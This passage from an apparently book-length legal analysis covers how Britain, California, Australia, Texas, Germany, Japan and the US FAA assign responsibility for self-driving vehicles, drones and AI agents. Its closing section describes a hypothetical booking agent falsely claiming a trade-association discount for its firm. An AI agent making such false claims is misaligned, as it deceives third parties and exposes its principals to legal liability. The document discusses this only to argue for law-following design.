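Thatcham asked 2,000 British car owners again in 2022 and got much the same answer. Of those surveyed, 52% believed that self-driving cars were on sale, rising to 77% among those aged 17 to 25. These surveys measure beliefs and temptations, not how many people actually doze off. But the belief is dangerous enough that a handbook warning isn't a good remedy. In research for the Department for Transport, people understood the Highway Code's explanation of the difference when they read it closely, but said they don't tend to consult the Code in daily life.

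From 7 January 2027, businesses may use any of eight terms to market a vehicle to British drivers only if the vehicle is authorised or on an older statutory list of self-driving vehicles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists the terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The restriction also covers grammatical variants, and breaching it is a criminal offence.

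Whether using words like "autonomous" or "self-driving" is an offence depends on the context. A manufacturer may advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because the phrase describes one feature and doesn't suggest that the car drives itself. A rental firm may offer a "self-drive van" if it is clear that the customer will drive. A developer may issue a press release about a "self-driving" trial with paying passengers and a safety driver, because none of them are end-users under the Act. However, a manufacturer commits an offence if it offers "self-driving software" to existing owners of its cars without authorisation.

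Tesla has used the name "Full Self-Driving", which contains one of the restricted terms, for a system that requires the driver's supervision. "Autopilot" doesn't contain one, so the use of a name like that would have to be prosecuted under another offence in the Act, which covers marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. That offence is harder to apply because it doesn't rely on a list of terms, so a prosecutor has to show that confusion was likely.

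The government said the restriction was meant to protect road safety, prevent companies from bypassing authorisation, and maintain public trust. It also has a commercial interest. In a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Department for Transport said it expected clearer terms to "drive future adoption, innovation and growth". Safety alone would justify the restriction. In March 2025 three students died in China in a crash involving a Xiaomi car in an assisted driving mode called "Navigation on Autopilot". The Chinese authorities tightened their rules on such names the following month, and Xiaomi changed its marketing to "assisted driving".

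The rule has an obvious counterpart for AI agents, which are often marketed as "autonomous". A small firm that takes the word literally may stop checking an agent that the developer designed for supervised use.

### California and Australia

California also makes the company answerable, but has done less to decide what should happen after a violation. For years, a police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026 at the latest (the State Assembly's paper gives 1 January), police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the process in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

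The officer records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the automated technology was on. She leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving presented a clear danger of injury. The DMV can then request video and data on speed, braking and steering.

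The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the system relies on companies to report their own tickets. The California State Assembly found no clear way for police to check that companies had done so, and no specified penalty. It also thought it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. By contrast, a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and may eventually lose her licence.

The notices could still be useful as evidence. Until 2026 the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, and it had taken action against just two companies. It can now also cut the size of a fleet, limit its area or hours, keep it off the road in certain weather, or require a person in the car. Repeated notices about the same junction would give the DMV grounds to impose one of these restrictions.

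Britain's sanctions are much more complete on paper. The government may also require police forces and councils to report incidents directly, so it would not depend on the accused company to report them, as California does. But Britain has no authorised self-driving cars to apply these rules to, whereas Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California in September 2025.

Australia's proposal is closer to the British design and influenced it. The National Transport Commission, which advises Australian governments on transport law, proposed an "automated driving system entity", a term the British law commissions also used in their first consultation paper. The Australian entity would be the company that certifies the system's safety when it first comes to market. It would have to keep the system safe, so far as reasonably practicable, for as long as the system was in use.

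Like workplace safety law, this general duty would let a regulator act against a careless company before any car had broken a traffic rule. Britain's continuing self-driving test has a similar effect, but it depends mainly on whether the vehicle still passes rather than on whether the company took enough care.

The Australian proposals are stricter than the British Act about the company's local presence and its executives' duties. The entity would need a corporate presence in Australia, and its executives would have a personal duty to exercise due diligence. The British Act requires only a postal and an electronic address to which the regulator can send notices, though later rules may require more. A senior manager in Britain is personally liable if she consents to or connives in certain offences about information, and for the marketing offences, neglect is enough. Neither rule gives her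 a general duty to see that the system is safe, so the British rules give a director less reason to ask about safety than an Australian-style duty would.

### Insolvent companies, skipped updates and wandering attention

Holding a company responsible works only if it stays in business and has enough money to meet its obligations. A carmaker might set up a subsidiary with few assets and have it registered as the responsible entity. Or an honest start-up might sell 20,000 cars and go bankrupt four years later, leaving nobody to update the software or pay a fine.

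The Act contains several safeguards. The financial test should keep out the shell companies with the fewest assets. The maximum fine may depend on the turnover of connected businesses, so a large parent company can't necessarily keep penalties small by using a small subsidiary. A company that gives up the role still answers for what happened while it held it. Injured people would mostly claim from the vehicle's insurer, so they wouldn't have to wait for the entity to pay.

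None of this would help the owners of the 20,000 cars. Without an entity, the cars would no longer meet the conditions of their authorisation, and the government could withdraw it. The owners would then have to drive the cars themselves, although they had bought them for their self-driving ability. A wealthy parent company isn't a guarantee either. General Motors stopped funding Cruise about a year after the crash. Regulators could require companies to set money aside for a successor, or to deposit their software with one. Without such a requirement, owners would rely on a financial test that measures a company's health on the day it applies, although the cars may last 15 years.

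Updates raise a different problem, because the company answers for a car it no longer possesses. Suppose it releases an urgent update and an owner ignores it for three months. The car then fails to give way at a junction where the update would have made it stop. The owner was in the driving seat but is immune, so the company answers for the infraction even though it had released the update.

The simplest answer is for the company to design the feature so that it won't engage until the owner installs a critical update. The Department for Transport has suggested requiring vehicles to recognise and enforce some of their own operating limits. If the company lets an outdated car go on driving itself, it is fair to hold the company responsible. An owner who blocks the update by tampering with the software is in a different position. Since 1 January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has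 covered its control software, and the offence of fitting unsuitable parts has covered software too. But updates can introduce faults of their own, and the department was still asking in its call for evidence which changes should require a fresh authorisation.

The most serious objection is that the user may be held responsible without a realistic chance to act. The law allows her to look away, then gives her perhaps 10 seconds to understand a situation she hasn't been following. If she fails, responsibility passes to her. A similar objection applies to holding the master ashore responsible.

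The British rules handle this better than IMO's Code does. The car has to alert the user to danger, so she isn't expected to notice it herself. The car must keep driving safely while it waits for her to respond, and must cope if she never does. She isn't responsible for a bad situation that already existed when she took over, or for a demand to take over that breaks the rules. The law therefore requires her only to stay awake, stay in the seat and respond to an alarm.

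Ten seconds is enough time to put both hands on a steering wheel, but it may not always be enough to work out why the traffic ahead is stopping. Taking over early is also a legal risk, because a user who takes the wheel at the sixth second immediately becomes the driver and loses the remaining four seconds of immunity. A cautious lawyer might advise her to wait, though a road safety expert would want her to take over if the car were heading for danger.

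The length of the period also matters to the company, because it determines when the user becomes responsible. According to the Department for Transport, the draft of the UN's newer regulation on automated driving set no minimum. It left each manufacturer to justify its choice in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The company would then propose when its own responsibility shrinks. It has some reason not to propose a very short period, since it must still show that the car can deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. But the regulator should test the proposed period on tired and distracted people. The department has asked for evidence of how safely people resume control.

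### What is in force

The UK Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but let the transport secretary choose when most of it would start. The parts not yet in force by June 2026 included the immunity, the rules on authorised self-driving entities, the offence of using a self-driving vehicle in a dangerous state, and the provisions on transition demands and police directions. So a driver in Britain who looks away because her car seems to be driving well is still answerable for everything it does.

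The provisions on software tampering and unsuitable software took effect in January 2026, and most of the part on permits for automated taxi and bus services took effect on 15 May. The power to restrict marketing terms is also in force, and the government used it in July to make the *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026). The wider offence of confusing marketing was not yet in force in June.

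The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles and it has taken effect. The principles must aim for cars that drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. In June 2026 a transport minister opened a consultation on a draft, which ran until 9 September (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government aims to have the whole framework in place in the second half of 2027.

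Companies haven't waited for it, and several were testing driverless vehicles in London in October 2026, hoping to carry passengers before the end of the year, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). No European city had a fully autonomous passenger service at the time.

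## A licensed fleet operator answers

The companies testing driverless cars in London hope to carry passengers with nobody in the driving seat. Such a car has no user-in-charge for the law to excuse, and nobody on board whose job is to notice a soft tyre, a smell of burning or a passenger who has collapsed. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the authorised self-driving entity is still responsible for how the car drives, but a licensed no-user-in-charge operator is responsible for the rest of the journey. The US aviation regulator has proposed a similar arrangement for drones, and Germany and Japan already have laws of this kind for driverless shuttles and taxis.

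### What a company can do that a driver can't

Governments have long licensed transport companies. A British haulage firm needs an operator's licence, and an airline needs an operating certificate. The firm's drivers and the airline's pilots also need their own licences. The newer schemes keep the company's licence but drop most of the individual ones.

Suppose a firm runs 200 driverless taxis in one city. At any hour of the night, one may have a puncture, a passenger may have left another's door open, and a police officer may be knocking on the window of a third. No one person could be on duty for all of this, but a company can train people, put them on shifts, log every call and hire a garage. Nobody has to watch any one taxi from start to finish, as long as somebody responds when it needs help.

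The company also learns things that no individual driver could. The owner of a car that brakes hard once under a railway bridge will probably forget about it, but a company that sees 30 of its taxis do so in a week has good reason to call the software developer.

A regulator can inspect a fleet more easily than a population of drivers. An official can visit one control room and check the maintenance records and training programme. She can also threaten to halt the firm's whole business by suspending its licence, which should give it a stronger reason to comply than a £100 fine would. That threat is harder to carry out, though, because a suspension would take 200 taxis off the road, including those that people rely on to get to hospital.

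### Britain's no-user-in-charge operator

The UK Parliament left most of the licensing rules to later regulations, but the Act sets their aim, which is to give the operator "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. Nobody holds a licence yet because the framework is not due until the second half of 2027.

The Department for Transport's examples of "problems" include maintenance, the limits of the automated driving system, passengers in difficulty, loads, and emergencies that involve the public or the authorities. An operator might have to track where each vehicle is, where it is going, how many people are in it and what it is carrying. It might also have to send out a support vehicle or talk to a passenger. The department also asked how operators should prevent and respond to crimes on board that a bus driver might have noticed, such as drug-taking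 or sexual assault.

The operator has to find out when something has gone wrong, but these duties don't require it to watch the road as a driver would. A car that needed an employee in the control room ready to brake wouldn't be travelling autonomously in the Act's sense, so it would fail the self-driving test and couldn't carry passengers on these terms.

Like self-driving entities, applicants for a licence must be of good repute and good financial standing, and able to carry out their duties competently. To judge repute, the Department for Transport suggested looking at whether an applicant had misled regulators anywhere in the world or ignored their directions. A firm with Cruise's history in California might struggle to pass that test. To judge finances, the department might look at past insolvency, unpaid court judgments, audited accounts and credit ratings. The government may give licensing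 work to the traffic commissioners, who already license lorry and bus firms. Operators that break their licence conditions can face sanctions including compliance notices, fines and the loss of the licence.

Operators will probably contract out some of the work, such as maintenance, data management or even the remote operations centre. The Department for Transport says that the operator would still have ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility. This is stricter than vicarious liability, which doesn't usually cover independent contractors. If a contractor's night shift in another country ignores an alarm, the operator still has to answer to the regulator. The department was still asking which conditions to place on outsourcing. It would be sensible to require that the operator can see the contractor's records and end the contract quickly, because otherwise it would be responsible for work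 it couldn't check.

The operator and the owner may share responsibility for a privately owned car. A family might one day buy a car that can collect a child from swimming with nobody else in it, but they would need a licensed operator to oversee the trip. The department expects that the operator might deal with breakdowns while the owner might still have to insure the car and keep it roadworthy, so the operator could be overseeing a car it had never inspected.

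### Advising a car and driving it

People in a remote operations centre can help a driverless car in two ways, and the Department for Transport wants to regulate the two differently. In remote assistance, an employee gives the automated driving system information or advice. She might identify an object in the road or suggest a path around it. The system keeps final responsibility for how the car drives, and her task shouldn't be safety-critical. In remote driving, she does all or part of the driving, which can include steering and braking.

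A remote driver would need a licence for the type of vehicle, and probably health and background checks. She would also face problems that a driver on board doesn't have, such as a delayed picture, a dropped connection, hacking or a poor sense of what is around the car. A steering wheel in an office also may not go through the approval process that covers a steering wheel in a car.

The department asked about three uses of remote driving. In the first, an employee moves a broken-down car to the side of the road at low speed. In the second, she takes over briefly, perhaps with passengers aboard, when a car meets something it can't handle even with advice. In the third, she routinely drives the parts of a trip outside the system's operational design domain. For example, a lorry could drive itself on the motorway, and a remote driver could take it the last two miles to the warehouse. This third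 use is close to an ordinary driving job done from a desk, and I think it needs ordinary drivers' rules on hours and rest.

Remote advice can be dangerous, even though it is clearly distinct from driving in theory. In January 2024, Waymo reported that one of its cars in San Francisco had gone through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. A moped rider entering the junction fell, although the car didn't hit the moped. The worker hadn't steered or braked the car. If an assistant tells a car that a rock ahead is a plastic bag, her answer is safety-critical even if her job is officially only to advise.

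A better test might be whether the car can check the advice and refuse it. If the car can detect that the suggested path is clear, it is fair to hold the developer responsible for the result. But if the car requested help because it couldn't detect whether the path was clear, the assistant made the decision, and her employer should be responsible for how it trained her and how much time it gave her. The same would apply to an employee who approves an AI agent's proposed payments when the agent can't confirm who the payee is.

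### Using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight

The 2024 Act adds section 34B to the Road Traffic Act 1988, which makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. Without this offence, a firm could put driverless vans on the road and not apply for an operator's licence. The family with the self-driving car would risk committing the same offence if they let their contract with the operator lapse and still sent the car to the swimming pool.

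Under the definition that the UK Parliament adopted, a licensed operator "oversees" a journey if the licensing rules impose requirements on it for that journey. The journey still counts as overseen if the control room staff fall asleep, although the operator has then broken its licence conditions and the regulator can punish it. This is a reasonable way to write a criminal offence, because a customer can find out whether a company has a licence but not whether its staff are paying attention.

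The definition of a no-user-in-charge journey is also broad, covering any trip by a suitably authorised vehicle if, at any point, the driverless feature is on or nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. So if an employee drives a van out of the depot, then gets out and lets it continue by itself, the whole trip needs an operator, including the part the employee drove.

When the government suspends a vehicle's authorisation, its driverless feature no longer counts as authorised for the purposes of section 34B. The suspension takes effect when the government notifies the self-driving entity, unless the notice gives a later time. If the fleet operator is a different firm, its fleet could become illegal before it hears of the suspension. The Act requires the government to make rules that reduce the chance of people unknowingly using a vehicle in this position. Those rules should require the entity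 to alert every operator at once, and preferably to stop the cars from setting off.

### Part 108

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108 in August 2025. The proposal covers routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody on the ground has to be able to see the drone.

Under the existing Part 107, eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* makes the remote pilot in command the "final authority" on the flight, even if she is flying for an employer. DroneLife, a trade publication, points out that a company wanting to go beyond the standard limits had to get permission in the name of one person, who took on the responsibility and the liability. That arrangement is awkward for a delivery business with 80 drones and a dozen staff.

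Part 108 would license the company instead and require it to fill two posts. The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if safety required it. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither person would need a pilot certificate.

As quoted by Pilot Institute, a training company, the proposal reuses the old wording to make the supervisor the "final authority" over every drone her company flies, most of which she would never look at. The remote pilot had that authority over only one drone, which she could see. So the proposal keeps a named individual, but her job would be to run a system of people and procedures, and it would make little sense to judge her on each flight.

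The company could apply for either of two kinds of approval:

- A permit would cover lower-risk work, with limits on the size of the fleet, the weight of the drones and the type of operation. The proposal capped a package-delivery permit at 100 active drones. The FAA expected to issue permits promptly.
- A certificate would cover bigger, heavier or faster operations. The FAA would examine the company thoroughly before issuing one and supervise it more closely afterwards. The company would also need a safety management system and a training programme.

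The FAA presents the two posts as a requirement for certificate holders. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-dusting pilots, read the full proposal as requiring permit holders to have them too (NAAA).

Several requirements would replace the pilot certificate. The company would have to ensure that its staff were qualified through training, experience or expertise. Staff would have to complete recurring training specific to their roles, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule*. The Transportation Security Administration would vet supervisors, coordinators and some other staff, with checks that could include fingerprints, immigration status and a watchlist. The FAA would approve the area where the company flew. Manufacturers would have to show that their drones met industry standards, and the drones would detect and avoid other aircraft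 that broadcast their position.

The company would also have to log the time, path and purpose of every flight, along with the names of the people assigned to it. It would have to report lost connections, unplanned landings, security breaches that led to a loss of control, and any operation that did more than $500 of damage to property. After a crash, an investigator could use the records to find out who was on duty, but couldn't take away that person's pilot certificate, because the person wouldn't have one. A coordinator fired for incompetence could presumably start at another company the following week.

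The FAA has not finished the rule. It reopened the comment period in January 2026, mainly to hear more about which aircraft should give way to which. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final text had been with a White House office for review since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December, but the agency missed an earlier deadline for the proposal by almost a year. Until the final rule comes out, the posts and limits described here are only proposals.

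### The person in the control room in Germany and Japan

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. A similar Japanese law took effect in April 2023. Both laws require a supervisor, but they differ considerably on who qualifies.

| Role | Who provides her | What she needs | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight coordinator (US proposal) | The drone company | Company training and a security check, but no pilot certificate | Oversees flights directly and intervenes if safety requires it |
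| Technical supervisor (Germany) | The vehicle's keeper, often the fleet company | A technical qualification, a driving licence and special training | Approves manoeuvres, switches off the automated driving, and contacts passengers after a safety stop |
| Supervisor of a driverless service (Japan) | The company that holds the permit | Company training, but no driving licence | Monitors the service, ends the automated driving if the monitoring equipment fails, and responds to accidents |

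The German technical supervisor must be a human being, but she doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. Suppose a driverless shuttle in Hamburg finds a removal van blocking its lane and can't pass without breaking a traffic rule by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send her the data she needs to judge it. She may approve the manoeuvre if it wouldn't endanger anyone. The shuttle must also check any manoeuvre she suggests herself, and refuse it if it would put people at risk.

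This puts remote assistance into statute, more precisely than anything Britain has yet produced. The human decides whether to depart from the ordinary rule, and the vehicle can block that decision on safety grounds. German law regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance in force since December 2025.

The implementing ordinance of 2022 typically required the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification. That seems excessive for deciding whether a shuttle may pass a removal van, a judgement millions of drivers make every day. It makes more sense for the supervisor's other task, interpreting the vehicle's fault reports. A fleet could have engineers interpret the reports and experienced drivers make the driving decisions, but only if the law let it divide the role.

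German law also puts duties on the keeper, who is usually the owner or the fleet company. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The supervisor has legal duties of her own, whereas the British Act puts the duty to respond to problems on the operator alone.

In Japan, a company needs a permit to run a self-driving service from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The commission asks the local mayor for an opinion, and the service must benefit local residents. The first permit went to a small service in the town of Eiheiji in 2023.

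The Japanese supervisor may work on board or remotely. Her main duties begin when something goes wrong. If the equipment she uses to monitor the vehicle fails, she must end the automated driving immediately. After an accident, she must alert the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, and send a colleague to the scene to deal with any danger on the road and report to the police. Together, the supervisor and her colleague carry out a driver's traditional duties to stop, help and report. Britain could usefully copy the requirement to send someone, because a remote supervisor can't put out a warning triangle.

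### Pilots, drivers and small firms object

Flying magazine reported that the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association opposed parts of Part 108. Much of the argument was about collisions. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that didn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, but not near airports, not in the busiest controlled airspace and not over the most densely populated areas. NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warned that many of the provisions would "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft.

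A crop-duster pilot flying at 50 feet can hardly give way to a small drone he can't see, but if they collide, he might be held responsible for breaking the right-of-way rule. The cheapest solution may be for him to carry a transmitter, but he would then be paying for a risk that the drone company created.

Diana Furchtgott-Roth replied, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the FAA had built in strong safety margins and considerable redundancy. She thought the risk to crewed flights was about as low as it could reasonably be. She may prove right, but the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

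A separate complaint is about the removal of the pilot certificate. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, wants a higher standard of accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. At a large American airline, the dispatcher works on the ground, shares responsibility with the captain for planning the flight, and needs an individual FAA certificate. Both the company and the individuals are therefore licensed.

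Supporters of the change can reply that a pilot's skills matter less because the flight coordinator would oversee aircraft that mostly fly themselves. The public would also lose little, since people can get the current certificate without flying a drone. Commercial UAV News describes the change as a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability, and an organisation that must repeatedly train its staff for a particular job may well prepare them better than a general test does.

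I find the dispatcher's side more convincing on one point. Having a personal licence to lose helps someone refuse when her manager wants 40 drones in the air in a rising wind. A coordinator with no licence has only her job to lose, and her manager controls that. The FAA could address this by protecting coordinators from punishment for grounding an aircraft and giving them the right to do so, much as a ship's master has overriding authority on safety.

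Drivers' unions want a person on board instead. In California the Teamsters backed bills to require a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. He argued in 2023 that the state's regulators already had the powers they needed. The union's safety argument has some force, because a person in the cab can deal with a shifting load or a fire straight away. The union is also worried about jobs, and the fleet model does little to address that. Control rooms employ people, but a company saves on labour only if it needs fewer staff there than it has trucks.

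Small operators complain about the paperwork. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, doubted that the average user could fly under the rule as proposed. The drone industry also objected to detailed design requirements and to security checks on so many kinds of staff. A farmer with one spraying drone can't spread the cost of a compliance department over a fleet the way a company with 500 drones can.

The FAA addresses this with the permit, and people who keep their drones in sight could go on using Part 107. Britain's Department for Transport says the tests of repute and finances should be proportionate so that they don't discourage new firms. Still, anyone who must be able to respond at any hour needs several employees or a contract with someone who has them. Some small operators will end up buying oversight from a larger competitor, and I doubt lighter requirements would do much to change that.

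### A taxi stops on a roundabout

In many services, the developer and the fleet operator will be the same company. Waymo, for example, is both in several American cities. When they are separate companies, each can blame the other.

Suppose a taxi company in Leeds holds a British operator's licence and runs cars whose self-driving entity is a software developer in Cambridge. One January night, road salt coats a sensor on one of the cars, and the car stops in the exit of a roundabout with a passenger inside.

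The developer answers for the stop itself, because stopping is part of driving. If the car illegally blocks the exit, that may be a traffic infraction, and the regulator can ask the developer why the car didn't reach a safer place while it could still detect its surroundings.

The taxi company is responsible for most of what happens next. Its control room staff have to notice the alert, speak to the passenger and call the police if traffic is building up. An employee might suggest that the car pull onto the verge, but the system rejects the suggestion because it can't detect whether the verge is clear. If the licence allows remote driving for recovery, a qualified driver in the control room could move the car at walking pace. Otherwise a recovery truck has to come. If the truck belongs to a contractor and takes two hours, the taxi company is responsible for the delay.

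The next morning, both firms want to know why the sensor was dirty. If the developer's manual requires daily cleaning in winter and the taxi company skipped two days, the taxi company has failed to maintain its fleet. If the company cleaned the sensor that afternoon, the developer has to explain why the car set off, or carried on, without detecting that the sensor was getting worse. If the manual recommended cleaning only once a week, the developer gave bad advice. But a taxi company that had already seen nine cars stop in the same way should have cleaned the sensors more often, whatever the manual recommended.

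Settling this requires the car's sensor data, which the developer probably holds, and the cleaning log, which the taxi company holds. The UK Parliament allowed the rules on sharing data to cover operators as well as self-driving entities, provided that the rules state the purpose. The two firms can also agree in advance who will reimburse whom, but their contract can't transfer the duties that each owes to the regulator.

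The Department for Transport expects some firms to hold both roles and has promised an integrated scheme for them. A combined firm would have the sensor data and the cleaning log in one place, and passengers would have only one company to complain to. However, a combined firm may prefer to fix the developer's mistakes quietly, whereas a separate taxi company has a strong reason to report them because it loses fares whenever a car stops.

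## The system itself is named as the operator

British law makes a company responsible for how a driverless taxi drives. In Texas, a 2025 statute names the automated driving system itself as the operator while it is driving the car, although any traffic ticket goes to a person or company because software can't pay one. Some legal scholars would go further, either by giving AI agents legal duties of their own or by allowing companies run entirely by AI to own property and defend lawsuits.

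### A driver with no feet

In November 2015 Google asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how the federal standards for building cars applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car would fit that description. Google suggested that the agency could ignore the references to a driver, read them as meaning the software, or apply some of them to whoever sat in the left front seat.

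In *Interpretation ID* (2016), NHTSA mostly identified the software as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

Treating the software as the driver made some rules workable. Controls that the driver must be able to reach could now be controls that the software can operate, and the driver no longer needed a seat. But the brake standard requires "a foot control", and NHTSA concluded that it couldn't interpret those words to fit a software driver, so Google would need an exemption or an amended rule. Many other standards lacked a usable test. For example, Google could send the view behind the car to the software instead of showing it in a mirror, but NHTSA had no way to check whether the software detected enough of it.

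Substituting the system for the driver did not serve the purpose of some rules. One standard requires a seat-belt warning at the driver's position. Software doesn't need that warning, but any passenger might forget to buckle up, so NHTSA recommended a warning that covered all passengers.

The letter covered only how manufacturers build cars, not who gets a speeding ticket, who pays after a crash or whether the software needs a licence. NHTSA limited its answer to Google's design and kept the right to change that answer. In a footnote, it also classed the software it had treated as the driver under the rule on mirrors as "motor vehicle equipment". Federal law makes manufacturers responsible for safety defects in their equipment.

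### Texas changes its operator

A 2017 Texas law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 545.453. Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2019), made the owner of the automated driving system the operator, even if the owner was not in the car, but "solely" for judging compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. The law also treated the system itself as holding the licence.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, in effect since September 2025, replaced that rule. The engaged system is now the operator, including for judging compliance with those laws, and nobody needs a driving licence. For a violation, the police cite the car's owner, or the authorisation holder if a company runs the car under a state authorisation.

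The change from "solely" to "including" could matter in court. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car could once argue that its owner, as operator, had broken the traffic law. Now the owner receives a ticket for what the software did, and a defence lawyer might say that the owner wasn't operating anything. The cyclist could still sue over defective software or poor maintenance, but those claims are harder to prove than a red-light violation. The legislature's reasons are hard to find. The statement of purpose in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) is instead about trucking firms' fear that requiring safety equipment would turn their contractors into employees.

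The new rule also leaves a gap for Level 3 vehicles. It makes the software the operator of any vehicle with a Level 3, 4 or 5 system, but the provision on citations covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car speeds while driving itself, the software is the operator, but the provision doesn't cover who receives the ticket. A police officer would presumably give it to the owner, who would have a decent argument against paying.

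After a collision, the statute requires the vehicle, someone acting for it or any human driver to follow the state's ordinary rules on crashes and crash reports. The car therefore has a legal duty, but the section doesn't identify who is at fault if nobody reports the crash.

In the state's ride-hailing law, "driver" now includes an automated vehicle, except in rules that by their nature reasonably apply only to humans. This wording saved the legislature a lot of redrafting. A driverless taxi, for example, must carry the same insurance as a ride-hailing driver. Courts may have to decide which rules apply only to humans. A ban on driving drunk obviously does, but a duty to help a passenger with a wheelchair would be harder to classify.

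### The company behind the operator

Texas has required commercial services without a human driver to hold an authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Applicants declare, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic law, can stop safely if the system fails, and have a recording device and insurance. They must also give the state a plan for emergency crews. There is no fee, and the authorisation doesn't expire. The Texas form has no equivalent of Britain's planned tests of repute and finances.

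A company that operates without authorisation commits a new offence every day. Once a company is authorised, the department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation on safety grounds only if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The company first gets time to fix the problem. If it appeals and no hearing takes place within 60 days, it automatically gets the authorisation back. A company whose vehicles keep blocking junctions would get tickets, but it could probably continue to operate.

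TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) gives the police a different definition of the operator, "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". A handout can't override a statute, and for a robotaxi the ticket should reach the same company under either definition. Read literally, the handout might make a passenger who taps "start ride" an operator. But its definition is more useful at the roadside than the statute's, because an officer can't question software and needs to know which company to call.

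Another Texas proposal, Hopper's *H.B. No. 5117*, would have made the driving system's manufacturer the operator "solely for the purpose of determining liability in the event of a collision". The bill would have added this to the 2017 rule, so one car would have had two operators, the system's owner for tickets and the manufacturer for crashes. It reached a committee in April 2025 and died on 2 June, according to BillTrack50's *TX HB5117* (2025). The bill would have given injured people a defendant with money, but it didn't settle whether the manufacturer would have to pay for every crash or only for careless ones, as a human driver does.

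Calling software the operator keeps old rules working and protects passengers from the charge that they were driving. But software can't pay a fine or fear losing a licence, so legislators who name it as the operator also have to name a person or company to bear the consequences. Texas did this for most tickets but not for a missing crash report. California did it by sending its notices to manufacturers.

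### Duties without liability

A duty is a requirement to act in a certain way, and liability is responsibility for the legal consequences of a breach. Usually the same person has both. But in Texas the software has the duty to stop at a red light, and a company is liable if it doesn't.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want to separate the two deliberately for AI agents. They would make an agent a "legal actor", which means that the law treats its actions as its own and imposes duties on it. It would need no rights. The law already gives rights to young children while expecting less of them than of adults, so the two can come apart. (The authors acknowledge that the historical example of people with duties and no rights is slavery, and reject it as a model.)

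The booking agent claimed a trade-association discount to which the architecture firm wasn't entitled. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that an AI agent's conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever the agent's legal status. O'Keefe and colleagues would require developers, at least in high-stakes settings, to design agents that refuse to make such a claim. An ordinary hotel booking may not be high-stakes, but if the requirement applied, the agent would serve the firm loyally within the law and tell the office manager that it couldn't find six rooms within her budget.

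They prefer design to punishment partly because lawsuits come after the harm. The hotel may never discover the false claim, may be unable to prove who caused it, or may win against a company with no money. They also think a firm shouldn't be able to escape a human booking clerk's duty not to lie to the hotel by replacing the clerk with software. Their case is strongest for government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits, and they want AI agents tested before they go into service there. They are less sure what to require of private companies, and suggest that developers might at least disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

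The agent still wouldn't pay the hotel. The paper lists possible duties for the people and companies that develop, possess, deploy or use agents. A developer might have to take reasonable care that its agent follows the law, or a deployer might be strictly liable if it doesn't. These duties mostly concern how the agent is built. A well-designed agent could still make a false claim, and the law would need a separate rule for who reimburses the hotel.

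One objection is that software is a tool, and nobody imposes duties on a knife. The authors reply that if a knife could tell it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Critics also fear that companies will blame the agent. The proposal is meant to prevent this by giving the companies duties too, though the Texas statute shows how easily one sentence about software can leave the humans' responsibility in doubt.

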